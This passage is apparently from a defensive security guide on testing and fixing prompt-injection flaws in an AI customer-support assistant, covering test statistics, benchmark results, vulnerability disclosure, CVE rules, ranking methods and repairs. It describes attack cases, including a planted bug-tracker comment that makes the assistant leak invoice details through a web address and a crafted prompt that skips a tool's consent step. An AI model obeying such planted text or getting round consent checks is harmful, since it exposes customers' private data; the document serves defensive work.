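If a test never fails in n independent runs, the highest failure rate p that is consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n test runs produce no failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 tries is below 5 per cent, the company would need about 5,840 runs without a failure.

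Comparing two versions also takes many runs. Suppose an update might have raised the attack success rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The formula from the inventory section gives about 1,140 runs per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. At one run per second, testing both versions takes about 38 minutes. The company has time to do that for every update to the answering model, but not for every configuration.

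These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often are not. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An automated attack tool succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Some attacks probably failed almost every time, while others succeeded within a few attempts.

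The same problem affects the company's 200 attack texts. Running each text ten times gives 2,000 runs. If those runs were independent, seeing no failures would put the failure rate below 0.15 per cent. But if each text either always works or never does, the 2,000 runs give no more information than 200, and the limit rises to 1.5 per cent. Once the company has run each text a few times, it will usually learn more from new texts than from further repeats.

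NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) draws a related distinction between a model's performance on the items in a benchmark and its performance on the wider population of similar items. Performance on the wider population is harder to estimate because the benchmark might contain unusually easy or hard items. NIST also shows how to separate variation between items from variation between runs of the same item. Testers can use this to decide whether to add more texts or run each one more times.

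Even the wider estimate covers only attacks like the ones tested. If all 200 texts are in plain English, a bound of 1 per cent doesn't apply to a comment that hides its instructions in a puzzle. Attackers also don't pick texts at random from the company's collection, so the bound isn't a limit on what they can achieve, however many runs the company does.

### Setting the pass rule

The rule for stopping a release should depend on what the failure means. If a customer's invoice reaches an outside address despite the session rule, one occurrence is enough to stop the release, however low the failure rate. The host was supposed to make this impossible, so the engineers have a bug to find.

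For failures that the host can't prevent, such as repeating a false claim from a bug page, the company needs to set an acceptable failure rate. It might require 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. That takes about 300 runs with no failures, or about 473 runs with at most one. The company must choose one of these plans before testing, because extending a test only after it fails makes passing by chance more likely.

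The shorter plan also rejects good releases. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the permitted rate, would fail the test 26 per cent of the time. Under pressure to release, someone may then suggest running the test again. An assistant with a true rate of 1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

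A single average can hide the failures that matter most. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, on five malicious tasks. The average attack success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The file theft had a low success rate but would have done far more damage than the email. *CASPER* (2026) proposes judging groups of closely related cases, on which the model should perform alike, rather than relying on an overall average or individual cases. For the assistant, the groups might be attempts to obtain invoices, attempts to change the recipient of a receipt, and attempts to spread false billing advice.

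The rule also needs a minimum standard for ordinary work, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass every attack test. In the same test run, the company should check that the assistant can still explain the two March charges.

### MCPSecBench: the same defence on three hosts

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for applications that use the Model Context Protocol, with 17 types of attack grouped by the part they exploit. They include client attacks such as prompt injection, protocol attacks such as intercepting messages between client and server, server attacks such as malicious tool descriptions, and host attacks such as escaping from a sandbox. The researchers tried each applicable attack 15 times on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor with its default settings.

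| Part attacked | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Protocol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Prompt injection on its own succeeded in none of 15 runs on Claude Desktop and in every run on Cursor. The Claude Desktop result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 18 per cent. Each platform ran a different model, so the results don't show whether the platform or the model caused the difference. The protocol attacks succeeded every time, but in a controlled environment that gave the attacker the access each attack requires, which a real attacker may not have.

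Yang and colleagues counted refusals separately from successes. Indirect prompt injection, which arrives through a tool's output, never succeeded on OpenAI's platform, but the platform never refused it either. All 15 attempts failed for unrelated technical reasons, so the zero success rate isn't evidence of security. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports a similar finding from WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases, and WASP's developers described much of the remaining security as "security by incompetence" because the agents weren't capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

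The researchers then added two published defences, MCIP and FAN. Averaged over the attacks they tested, MCIP blocked 17.9 per cent and FAN blocked 28.9 per cent. MCIP cut the success rate of data theft on Claude Desktop from 100 per cent to zero. On OpenAI's platform it only reduced the rate to 86.7 per cent, and on Cursor it made no difference. In a few cases an attack succeeded more often with a defence switched on, although 15 runs are too few to show that the defence caused this. The support company therefore can't rely on a filter test that a supplier ran in someone else's host.

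### Attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less informative as developers train models and filters to resist it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most of the defences it examined failed most of the time against attackers who adapted to them, even though almost no attacks had succeeded in the originally reported tests.

The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same effect in a single model. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks for this model using one set of office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

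Competitions put the same pressure on newer models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on agents using 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. In a later contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one succeeded against each of the 13 models tested. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. If the support company uses one of the weaker models, its tests should include attacks that defeated stronger ones.

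Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, think that human red-teamers may be running out of easy successes against the best models, especially Google's Gemini models. They therefore built a more capable automated attacker. It reliably made models follow instructions planted in tool outputs, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks.

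Their planted instructions asked for random harmless actions, much like the comment that asked for limericks. This tests whether a model ignores instructions in outside text, without help from its knowledge that stealing data is wrong. A model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse to email an invoice to a stranger, so the result doesn't measure how often serious attacks would succeed. But attackers can disguise a harmful request as a routine one. The company shouldn't stop searching for new attacks because of a good public benchmark score.

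In practice, this means giving testers full knowledge of the filter and system prompt, a fixed number of attempts, and permission to revise each attack after it fails. The results should include the number of attempts, because finding no successful attack in 50,000 attempts is much stronger evidence of security than finding none in 50.

### What each method finds and misses

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
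|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Known weaknesses that return, differences between versions | Attacks that are new or specific to the application |
| Automated attack search | Wordings that defeat a particular model or filter | Goals and routes that nobody gave the search program |
| Human red-teaming | Unexpected routes through several tools, ways to fool the people who approve actions | Rare failures that take thousands of runs to appear |
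| Data-flow analysis | Recorded paths from private data to outside recipients, whichever model is in use | False answers, wrong labels, tools missing from the inventory |
| Production monitoring | Silent changes, real attacks, unexpected uses | Attacks that leave no trace in the logs |

Data-flow analysis uses the code and the inventory to trace which data can reach which tool. It is worth doing first because it can rule out whole groups of attacks before testing. If a receipt can only go to the address on the customer's account, testers don't need to try thousands of wordings that ask for a different address, and can concentrate on the text of the message.

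Production monitoring is the only method in the table that observes the application with real customers and current documents. But it detects an attack only after the attack has begun, so the company still needs to test before release.

Developers also need tools for more ordinary failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) mentions ToolFuzz, which fuzzes the software that runs a tool, and ChainFuzzer, which looks for faults in sequences of tools. It finds no comprehensive framework for handling behaviour that varies across models, prompts, tools, memory and outside systems, so the company will have to combine several methods itself.

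### Testing after a change

When engineers change a conventional program, they can often trace which tests the change might affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's agent, points out that engineers can't tell directly from a change to an agent which test questions it affects. For example, adding a sentence about refunds to the system prompt might alter how the model treats a comment on a bug page.

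The usual solution is a regression set, a fixed collection of tests that the company repeats after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running one automatically whenever the model, prompt template, retrieval ranking or document collection changes significantly. The set contains important everyday tasks and past failures. The wording of an answer may change between versions, so the tests check for broken requirements, such as a leaked invoice or a missing refusal.

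The company should keep this set fixed so that it can compare versions, and add new attacks to a separate collection. If it adds them to the fixed set, a rise in the success rate could come from the new attacks rather than from changes to the application.

Covering arrays also reduce the number of retests. Adding a fifth answering model would create 737,280 new configurations but only 39 new pairs of values, and as few as five configurations could cover those pairs. Testing five configurations with 200 texts, ten runs each, takes 10,000 runs, or less than three hours. Covering every triple that includes the new model takes at least 20 configurations, and covering every quadruple that includes it takes at least 60.

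| Change | Tests it should trigger |
|---|---|
| Answering model | The full regression set on the configuration in use, about 1,140 runs per version to compare attack rates, at least five configurations to cover the new pairs, and a fresh attack search |
| Embedding model or index | A check that questions and documents use the same embedding model, known questions with known correct pages, attempts to retrieve pages the user may not see, a search for deleted pages, and planted pages |
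| Tool definition or server | A sandbox run to confirm the tool's capability labels, attacks in both its description and its output, and every permitted pairing with another tool |
| System prompt | The full regression set, ordinary customer questions, and long conversations that try to override the new instructions |
| Permission | The host's check of all 4,096 tool sets, made-up calls sent directly to the tool, a new data-flow analysis, and attacks that try to use the added access |

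*AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that routes 93 per cent of tickets correctly on Monday and 71 per cent on Wednesday, after the provider silently updates its model. Nobody notices until customers complain. If the daily check from the inventory section raises an alarm, the company should run the same tests as it would for a new answering model, even though the model's name is unchanged.

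Help-centre pages are edited too often to run a full test after each change. A nightly test of that day's index, using a few dozen known questions and planted pages, would catch the larger problems. An urgent security fix can go out after the host checks and a short set of regression tests, with the remaining tests to follow within days.

### Signs of a misleading test programme

Someone judging another company's programme will usually see only a summary of the results. These are reasons to ask for more:

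- The summary gives an attack success rate without the number of runs, the attempts allowed per attack, or the versions and permissions in use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends reporting versions and permissions along with the computing budget, the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts, and performance on ordinary tasks.
- Testers counted every failed attack as a successful defence. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) separates attacks that the model refused, attacks that delivered only part of their malicious content, attacks that another layer intercepted, and attacks that succeeded. A crash belongs in none of these groups.
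- The attacks are older than the defence, and nobody revised them after they failed.
- Testers sent attacks straight to the model, or used a different filter, prompt or set of tools from the one customers use.
- The programme ranks models using a single entry point, such as tool outputs.
- The company repeated failed tests until they passed and reported only the last result.
- The summary doesn't list what the testers left out. OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings in their own right.
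- The inventory shows a change to a model, tool or permission after the date of the last test.
- The conclusion goes further than the tests. A NIST draft on automated benchmarks advises evaluators to state their uncertainty and avoid overgeneralising, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site. "No successes in 300 runs of these attacks" is a result that a reader can use, while "secure against prompt injection" is a claim that no set of tests can support.

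## Receiving reports, naming flaws and deciding what to fix first

The tests will miss some flaws, which customers or outside researchers will report. A report about a conventional program can be short, because the same malformed file usually crashes the same version every time. The support assistant may follow a planted comment only four times in 50, so an analyst who uses the wrong configuration or stops after a few tries may not reproduce the flaw.

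### What a report should contain

Cattell and Ghosh (2024), who study coordinated disclosure (telling suppliers before the public) for machine learning, point out that a problem in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. A screenshot of one bad answer doesn't meet it. A usable report on the assistant, with invented values, might look like this:

```
result: assistant put invoice details into a web address and requested it
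attempts: 50, on 6 October 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC
outcomes: 4 leaks, 31 ignored the comment, 12 refusals, 3 tool errors
leaking sessions: 7731, 7745, 7760, 7768
release: 2026-10-05.2
tools used: issue tracker, customer records, web pages
planted text: attached, posted as third comment on bug 4182
question typed: attached, same wording every time
account: reporter's own test account
evidence: web server log with four matching requests
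```

An outside reporter can't see the filter version or the text that the assistant retrieved. The company can recover these details by showing a session number and a release number in the chat window and logging the configuration, the retrieved chunks and every tool call for each session. The log needs to include the text of the chunks, because a writer may edit the help-centre page or the attacker may delete the comment before anyone reads the report.

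Fazelnia and colleagues propose a standard record with 15 fields, including the model's details, the root cause, the exploitability and the mitigation. It has no field for the number of attempts or the success rate, so a company that adopts this format should add both.

The intake team also has to reject false reports. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, speakers described AI-written reports with fabricated evidence or references to nonexistent files and functions. Participants said that obviously bad reports were disappearing and polished writing no longer indicates a sound report. They asked for short reports with a working demonstration, a test and, where possible, a proposed fix. Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is building a tool called MINT that checks whether the things a report refers to exist, then leaves the judgement to a person. For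 the assistant, the equivalent check is looking up the four session numbers, which takes a few minutes.

A language model can help sort reports, but attackers can manipulate it, as Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned at the same forum. A report on prompt injection will normally contain a working injection, so the sorting model should have no tools and no authority to close a case.

### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

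A failure that appears in four of 50 attempts has an observed rate of 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.2 to 19.2 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, an analyst needs 36 attempts if the true rate is 8 per cent and 134 if it is 2.2 per cent. It makes sense to plan for 134, which take just over two minutes at one run per second.

The analyst rebuilds the release from the inventory, restores the document snapshot from that day, and posts the comment in the same position on a test copy of the tracker. If all 134 attempts fail, either the report is wrong or something differs between the two set-ups; for example, the provider may have changed the model. The case should stay on file as "not reproduced in this configuration", with the configuration attached, because a later report may supply the missing detail.

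Once the failure appears, the analyst can switch off or replace one component at a time. If the leak normally occurs in 8 per cent of attempts but never in 36 attempts without the web-page tool, that tool is probably necessary for the attack. Repeating the test with an older filter or another model shows whether those matter too. The analyst can then list the components that contribute to the flaw and use that list as a first draft of which suppliers to contact.

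### Whom to notify

For the leak through a web address, the company might send these notices:

| Party | What to send | What the party could change |
|---|---|---|
| The company's host team | The full report | The tool's label, the session rule |
| Supplier of the web-page tool | The request that carried the data | Which addresses the tool will fetch |
| Model provider | Attack text, success rate, exact snapshot name | Resistance of later versions |
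| Filter supplier | Attack text | Detection of this wording |
| Operator of the issue tracker | A link, if a real attacker has posted the comment | Removal of the comment |

The outside parties don't need real customer data. They must all agree on a publication date, because attackers can use the filter supplier's description of the attack if it appears before the company has fixed its host. Legal reporting deadlines can override the agreed date. Some AI suppliers publish no address for security reports, but a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC may be able to reach them.

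The company should keep one record per case, with the date of each notice and reply, to track who knows what. In January, members of the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the CVE Program, agreed that coordinating between several organisations through email threads is inefficient and makes a case's history hard to follow.

### Which flaws can get a CVE identifier

More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities or CNAs, can assign CVE identifiers. Many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, an organisation higher in the program decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and can direct another CNA to assign one.

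The 72-hour expectation for assigning a CVE ID causes confusion. According to the CVE Board's January minutes, the period starts after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. In the case the Board discussed, a supplier did not at first regard a reported problem as a vulnerability, and a second CNA, acting for the researcher, eventually published the record.

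Several of the rules affect composed applications. They come from version 4.0, and anyone applying them should check version 4.1, which is now current.

| Rule | Example from the support assistant |
|---|---|
| CNAs must not decide on the type of technology alone | The presence of a language model is no reason to refuse |
| Insecure default settings count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented non-default changes by an authorised user generally don't | An MCP server that ships without a login counts, while a documented option to remove the login probably doesn't |
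| Getting past a detector doesn't generally count unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern | A new wording that passes the filter usually gets no identifier |
| Conditions that depend on each other to cause a vulnerability count as one | Two errors that cause a leak only together get one identifier |
| Products that were never publicly available don't generally get identifiers | A flaw in a staff-only version gets none |

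CNAs assign identifiers for prompt injection in applications. One record, in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, covers a flaw in the GitLab development platform that let an attacker extract a private issue. Another, in GCVE, covers Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for AI agents. The package's Python tool asked a person for consent before running code, but a crafted prompt could call it through a second tool, which ran calls in batches, with a setting that skipped the consent step. The two tools were more dangerous together than either was alone. Because Amazon shipped both in one package, it could assign one identifier and fix the problem in version 0.8.5.

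The support assistant's leak is harder to name, because no one tool is faulty. The company could treat the whole assistant as the product and request an identifier, but its customers would have nothing to install. A warning would help companies that have connected similar tools, but a record about someone else's assistant wouldn't match anything in their inventories. The CVE Board noted a related gap in August 2025. It said that attackers increasingly exploit exposures that come from configuration, and that the industry has no system that identifies those on the scale that CVE identifies software flaws.

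### Whether models should have identifiers

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for whether a model should get a CVE. The first is whether the model failed at inference, its intended function, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to manipulated inputs and training data extraction. It compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes attackers' text to it. The one exception NVIDIA allows is a model whose training data someone deliberately poisoned, since users can look for and remove the specific weights that were altered.

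The argument is strong where a flaw affects all models alike, but models also differ in ways that matter to users. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, the same planted text succeeded far more often against some models than others, so a company could respond by choosing another model. But an identifier couldn't guarantee that the success rate would stay the same after the provider changed the model or the customer changed the host.

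Fazelnia and colleagues want a separate AI vulnerability database with its own identifiers and its own catalogue of weaknesses. Their sample record describes membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's data was in a training set. It lists Google's and Amazon's cloud services as affected, with a severity of 9.0. But the record supports NVIDIA's position, because the attack applies to many models and the suggested mitigations, such as rounding the model's outputs, are general advice. Their claim that the existing catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), had no equivalent for AI is also out of date, since the GitLab and Amazon records both use CWE-1427, an entry for untrusted input in prompts.

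Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* instead favours adding new AI vulnerability standards to existing frameworks such as the CVE Program. This would save companies from searching a second database, but it leaves open which model flaws would qualify.

The CVE Program's AI working group leans towards NVIDIA's position. In January 2025 it was still clarifying terms and working on a survey about CVE assignment (CVE Program, 2025). By October it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, which it presented to the CVE Board (2025). The draft covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, and the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. Board members wanted a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or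 a blog post. As a draft, the playbook doesn't bind the CNAs.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57 per cent were relevant to AI, and most of those were traditional software flaws. Model flaws may be scarce in the records because they are rarely worth an identifier, or because people who find them don't expect to get one.

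### The dispute over MCP's STDIO transport

To connect to an MCP server on the same machine through the STDIO transport, a host runs a command that starts the server, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this design a systemic vulnerability. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports both sides of the dispute.

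OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users enter the command for starting a custom MCP server. Any operating-system command a user entered would run on the application's machine, even if no MCP server started. The researchers first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. LangChain and Anthropic both told them it was expected.

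Anthropic's reason was that the user must explicitly permit the change to the settings file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters and to make developers responsible for securing the code. OX replied that developers aren't security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix a problem in the official code they trust.

Anthropic's reason works for a desktop program, where the person who approves the command owns the machine. On a web service, a stranger may be typing a command that runs on someone else's machine. But a function for starting programs has to run whatever command it receives, and the obvious mistake in GPT Researcher was to let users choose the command. On that view, the application should get the CVE identifier. OX's campaign partly fits this, since more than 30 disclosures led to ten CVE identifiers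 and to patches in many projects.

Many projects made the same mistake, which is also evidence for OX's side. Shared code that accepted only commands from a list approved by the developer would have prevented many of these cases, but it would also break some applications that depend on the present behaviour. OX's estimate of 200,000 servers at risk is less useful because it counts all servers running the code, rather than only those that let strangers supply a command. OX did, however, run commands on six live services with paying customers.

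While the parties disagree, whoever runs the application carries the risk. The support company should write the startup command for every server into its host's code and check that no web form, document or model output can alter it.

### More reports than people can process

The CVE Program recorded 48,171 vulnerabilities in 2025. By mid-April 2026 it had added 18,247, which was 27.9 per cent more than in the same period a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). FIRST had forecast about 50,000 for 2026, while the researcher Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135. At the average rate up to mid-April, 174 a day, the full-year total would be about 63,500.

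The work of handling vulnerability reports has kept growing. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports that by early August GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026, and that CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at once. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that AI-written reports were mostly inaccurate until about April and have been mostly valid since. The remaining bad reports are so convincing that maintainers may find it quicker to make the suggested change than to disprove them.

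These totals don't measure danger. Gamblin told the July forum that CVE is a naming system and that only a small fraction of its records need urgent action. The totals also don't directly measure what AI has discovered, because each finding has to pass human review before it becomes a record, as Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out.

OpenAI and Anthropic now have temporary CNA status under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for six months before a review. They must supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They may not assign an identifier for a product whose supplier is already a CNA. For other suppliers' products, they can assign and publish one after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so, but they must notify the supplier before public disclosure. A company that isn't a CNA therefore needs someone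 to check its security mailbox at weekends.

Companies get less help with interpreting the records. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds severity scores and lists of affected products. Since April 2026, NIST has done this for a narrower range of records, so a missing NVD score may only mean that NIST hasn't assessed the flaw. Matching a record to a product is also often difficult because suppliers use inconsistent names. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended at the forum that companies include package URLs (standard addresses for software packages) in their bills of materials and search by those URLs.

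CISA has issued a binding directive to US federal agencies on prioritising vulnerabilities and urges private organisations to follow it too. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability response branch, wants security leaders to be ready to persuade their superiors that never patching a vulnerability can be an option.

### Methods for ranking

The common methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers | Main limit for a composed application |
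|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is this vulnerability? | Scorers usually assess one flaw in one product |
| EPSS | How likely are attackers to exploit it in the next 30 days? | Covers only flaws with CVE identifiers |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | Have attackers already exploited it? | Covers only flaws with CVE identifiers, and only known attacks |
| SSVC | What should this organisation do about it? | Someone must know how the organisation uses the product |
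| AIVSS | How severe is this flaw in an AI system? | Still a proposal |
| VEX | Does the flaw affect this product? | The supplier may not know what else is connected |

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, and CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities can help decide which flaws in the assistant's libraries to fix first. The security vendor Expel used both to assess more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs and put the actual exploitation risk at 4.2 per cent, which is a reason not to treat every AI-related CVE as an emergency. That figure doesn't cover the assistant's data leak, which has no CVE identifier and therefore no EPSS score.

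Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. CISA's version asks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control or information they would gain, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The answers lead to one of four responses, from routine tracking to immediate action. CISA has published its answers to the first three questions for several prompt-injection flaws, including one recorded by CIRCL (2026) in REMS, a product from OpsTree Solutions:

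| Product | What the attacker gains | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A private issue | None | No | Total |
| Strands Agents Tools | Ability to run code on the agent's machine | None | No | Total |
| REMS | The assistant's internal instructions | Proof of concept | No | Partial |

The GitLab flaw has a medium CVSS score of 6.4. A team that sorted only by that score might leave the flaw for weeks, but a team using the SSVC decision tree would respond faster if its private issues contained passwords. CNAs don't commonly supply SSVC answers, but the pilot for AI laboratories recommends that they try.

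Fazelnia and colleagues argue that CVSS fits AI badly because a fixed score can become outdated as a system's behaviour changes, harm such as worse decisions is hard to count, and there are no measures for attacks on data and models. They suggest regular rescoring and new AI-specific measures. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* is an attempt at an AI-specific scoring method, aimed mainly at language models and cloud deployments. It could help a company compare its own flaws if the same people score them all. Scores from different companies would be harder to compare, since experts already disagree on scores under the simpler CVSS.

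AI models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a single number. Galinkin reported that models may do better when they assess each CVSS attribute separately against its definition, which also lets a person check the reasoning.

Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format in which a supplier states whether its product is affected by a vulnerability, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. A supplier might state "not affected" because its product includes a library but never calls the library's faulty function. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot from April to July 2026 in which Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens could add such statements to the CVE records of components they use. This should spare customers much repeated work. However, a "not affected" statement covers the product as its supplier knows it, and the maker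 of one MCP server can't tell which other servers a customer has connected.

### Why component scores can understate a combination flaw

A flaw's CVSS score is zero if it has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Judged alone, the tracker, the records tool and the web-page tool have no such effect, so each scores zero. Any sum or average of their scores is therefore also zero.

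Scored together as a single flaw, they get a different result, 6.5 under CVSS 3.1. The attack comes over the network, isn't complex and needs no special access, but it requires a customer to ask about the bug. It causes a serious loss of confidentiality. Analysts may score chains this way under CVSS, but somebody must first notice the chain, and public records, such as those for the Git and Filesystem servers, rarely show it. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for CVE records to describe such relationships.

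Even the 6.5 score doesn't measure how often the attack works or how many people it reaches. If the assistant reads bug pages in 600 sessions a month and an attacker has planted the comment on all those pages, a success rate of 8 per cent means about 48 leaks a month.

### Ranking three reports

Suppose three reports reach the support company on the same morning, and nobody has yet corrected the label on the web-page tool. The first is the leak described above. The second is a CVE for the library that reads uploaded PDFs. The third comes from an employee who found that, when staff use the assistant, text on an internal wiki page can make it send customers' billing details through the webhook.

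| | Tracker comment | PDF library | Wiki page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published CVSS score | None | 9.8 | None |
| Can an attacker's input reach the flaw? | Yes, in 600 customer sessions a month | No, the tool never calls the faulty function | Yes, in 20 staff sessions a month |
| Who can write the input? | Anyone with a free tracker account | Any customer | 300 employees |
| What can the affected part access? | One customer's records, any web address | Files inside a sandbox | Every customer's billing details, the webhook |
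| Successes in testing | 4 of 50 | Not applicable | 30 of 50 |
| Priority | First | Third | Second |

A list sorted by published scores would put the library first and might omit the other two. Taking reachability into account moves the library to last place, provided an engineer has confirmed that the tool never calls the faulty function. It may still be the first of the three to be fixed, because the fix may be quick. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. If the new version passes the company's automatic tests, the company should install it without that debate.

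The other two are closer in priority. The wiki attack works more often, and one success could expose every customer, but the attacker must be an employee or have stolen an employee's account. Anyone on the internet can post the tracker comment today, so it comes first. If support staff paste customers' emails into the wiki, however, strangers can write that attack's input too, and the wiki report should move to the top.

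## Repairing flaws across models, documents, tools and permissions

The tracker comment is at the top of the company's list. In four of 50 attempts, it made the assistant put a customer's invoice details into a web address and request that address. The company has seven possible repairs. The times below are rough estimates for a small team with an accurate inventory.

| Repair | Who can apply it | Time to take effect |
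|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool | Whoever runs the host | Minutes |
| Narrow a permission | Host team or the tool's operator | Hours |
| Add a filter rule | Company or filter supplier | Hours to a day |
| Change the system prompt | Support team | About a day, with tests |
| Remove a document and rebuild the index | Owner of the document, then the company | One or two days, with checks |
| Update a library or server | Its maintainer, then the company | Days to months |
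| Replace or retrain the model | Company can replace it, but only the provider can retrain it | Weeks to months |

The two fastest repairs are also the most dependable, because ordinary code enforces them whatever the model does. In conventional software, by contrast, a quick workaround is usually weaker than the patch that follows. Both repairs reduce what the assistant can do.

### From switching off a tool to updating a server

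Switching off the web-page tool closes this route, however the comment is worded and whichever model reads it. The comment stays on the bug page, so the assistant might still repeat false claims from it, and data could leave through another tool if the session has one. Customers also can no longer ask about a web page. As with any removed tool, the host should end the conversations that used it.

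Narrowing the tool's permission restores some of what customers lost. The host could let the tool fetch pages only from a fixed list of sites, such as the company's status page and two partners' documentation, so a request to an attacker's site would fail. However, the list is only safe if none of those sites forwards requests elsewhere or shows its visitor logs to strangers. The company should also correct the tool's label in the inventory, since the wrong label was the original mistake. The session rule will then stop the unrestricted tool from running alongside customer records.

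A filter rule can block this comment's wording. David C advises caution with such rules because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. A rule is still worth adding if someone is posting the same comment on hundreds of bug pages, since it reduces leaks while the host team works. But it may also block innocent messages, such as a customer asking why invoice links contain an account number.

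Changing the system prompt can make the model less likely to follow the comment, but can't guarantee it. It can also have side effects. In the AgentDojo tests described earlier, repeating the user's instruction reduced attacks through tool outputs but increased attacks through tool descriptions. *Trace2Skill* (2026) measured the effect of adding to an agent's written instructions one piece at a time. One addition fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. Most of the newly broken tasks had nothing to do with the added text. These tests measured ordinary performance, not security, but a system prompt is also a set of written instructions, so even a one-sentence change needs to be tested on the full regression set.

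To remove the document, the company must ask the tracker's operator to delete the comment, and the attacker can post another a minute later. Removal works better for the company's own help centre, where only 14 people can write.

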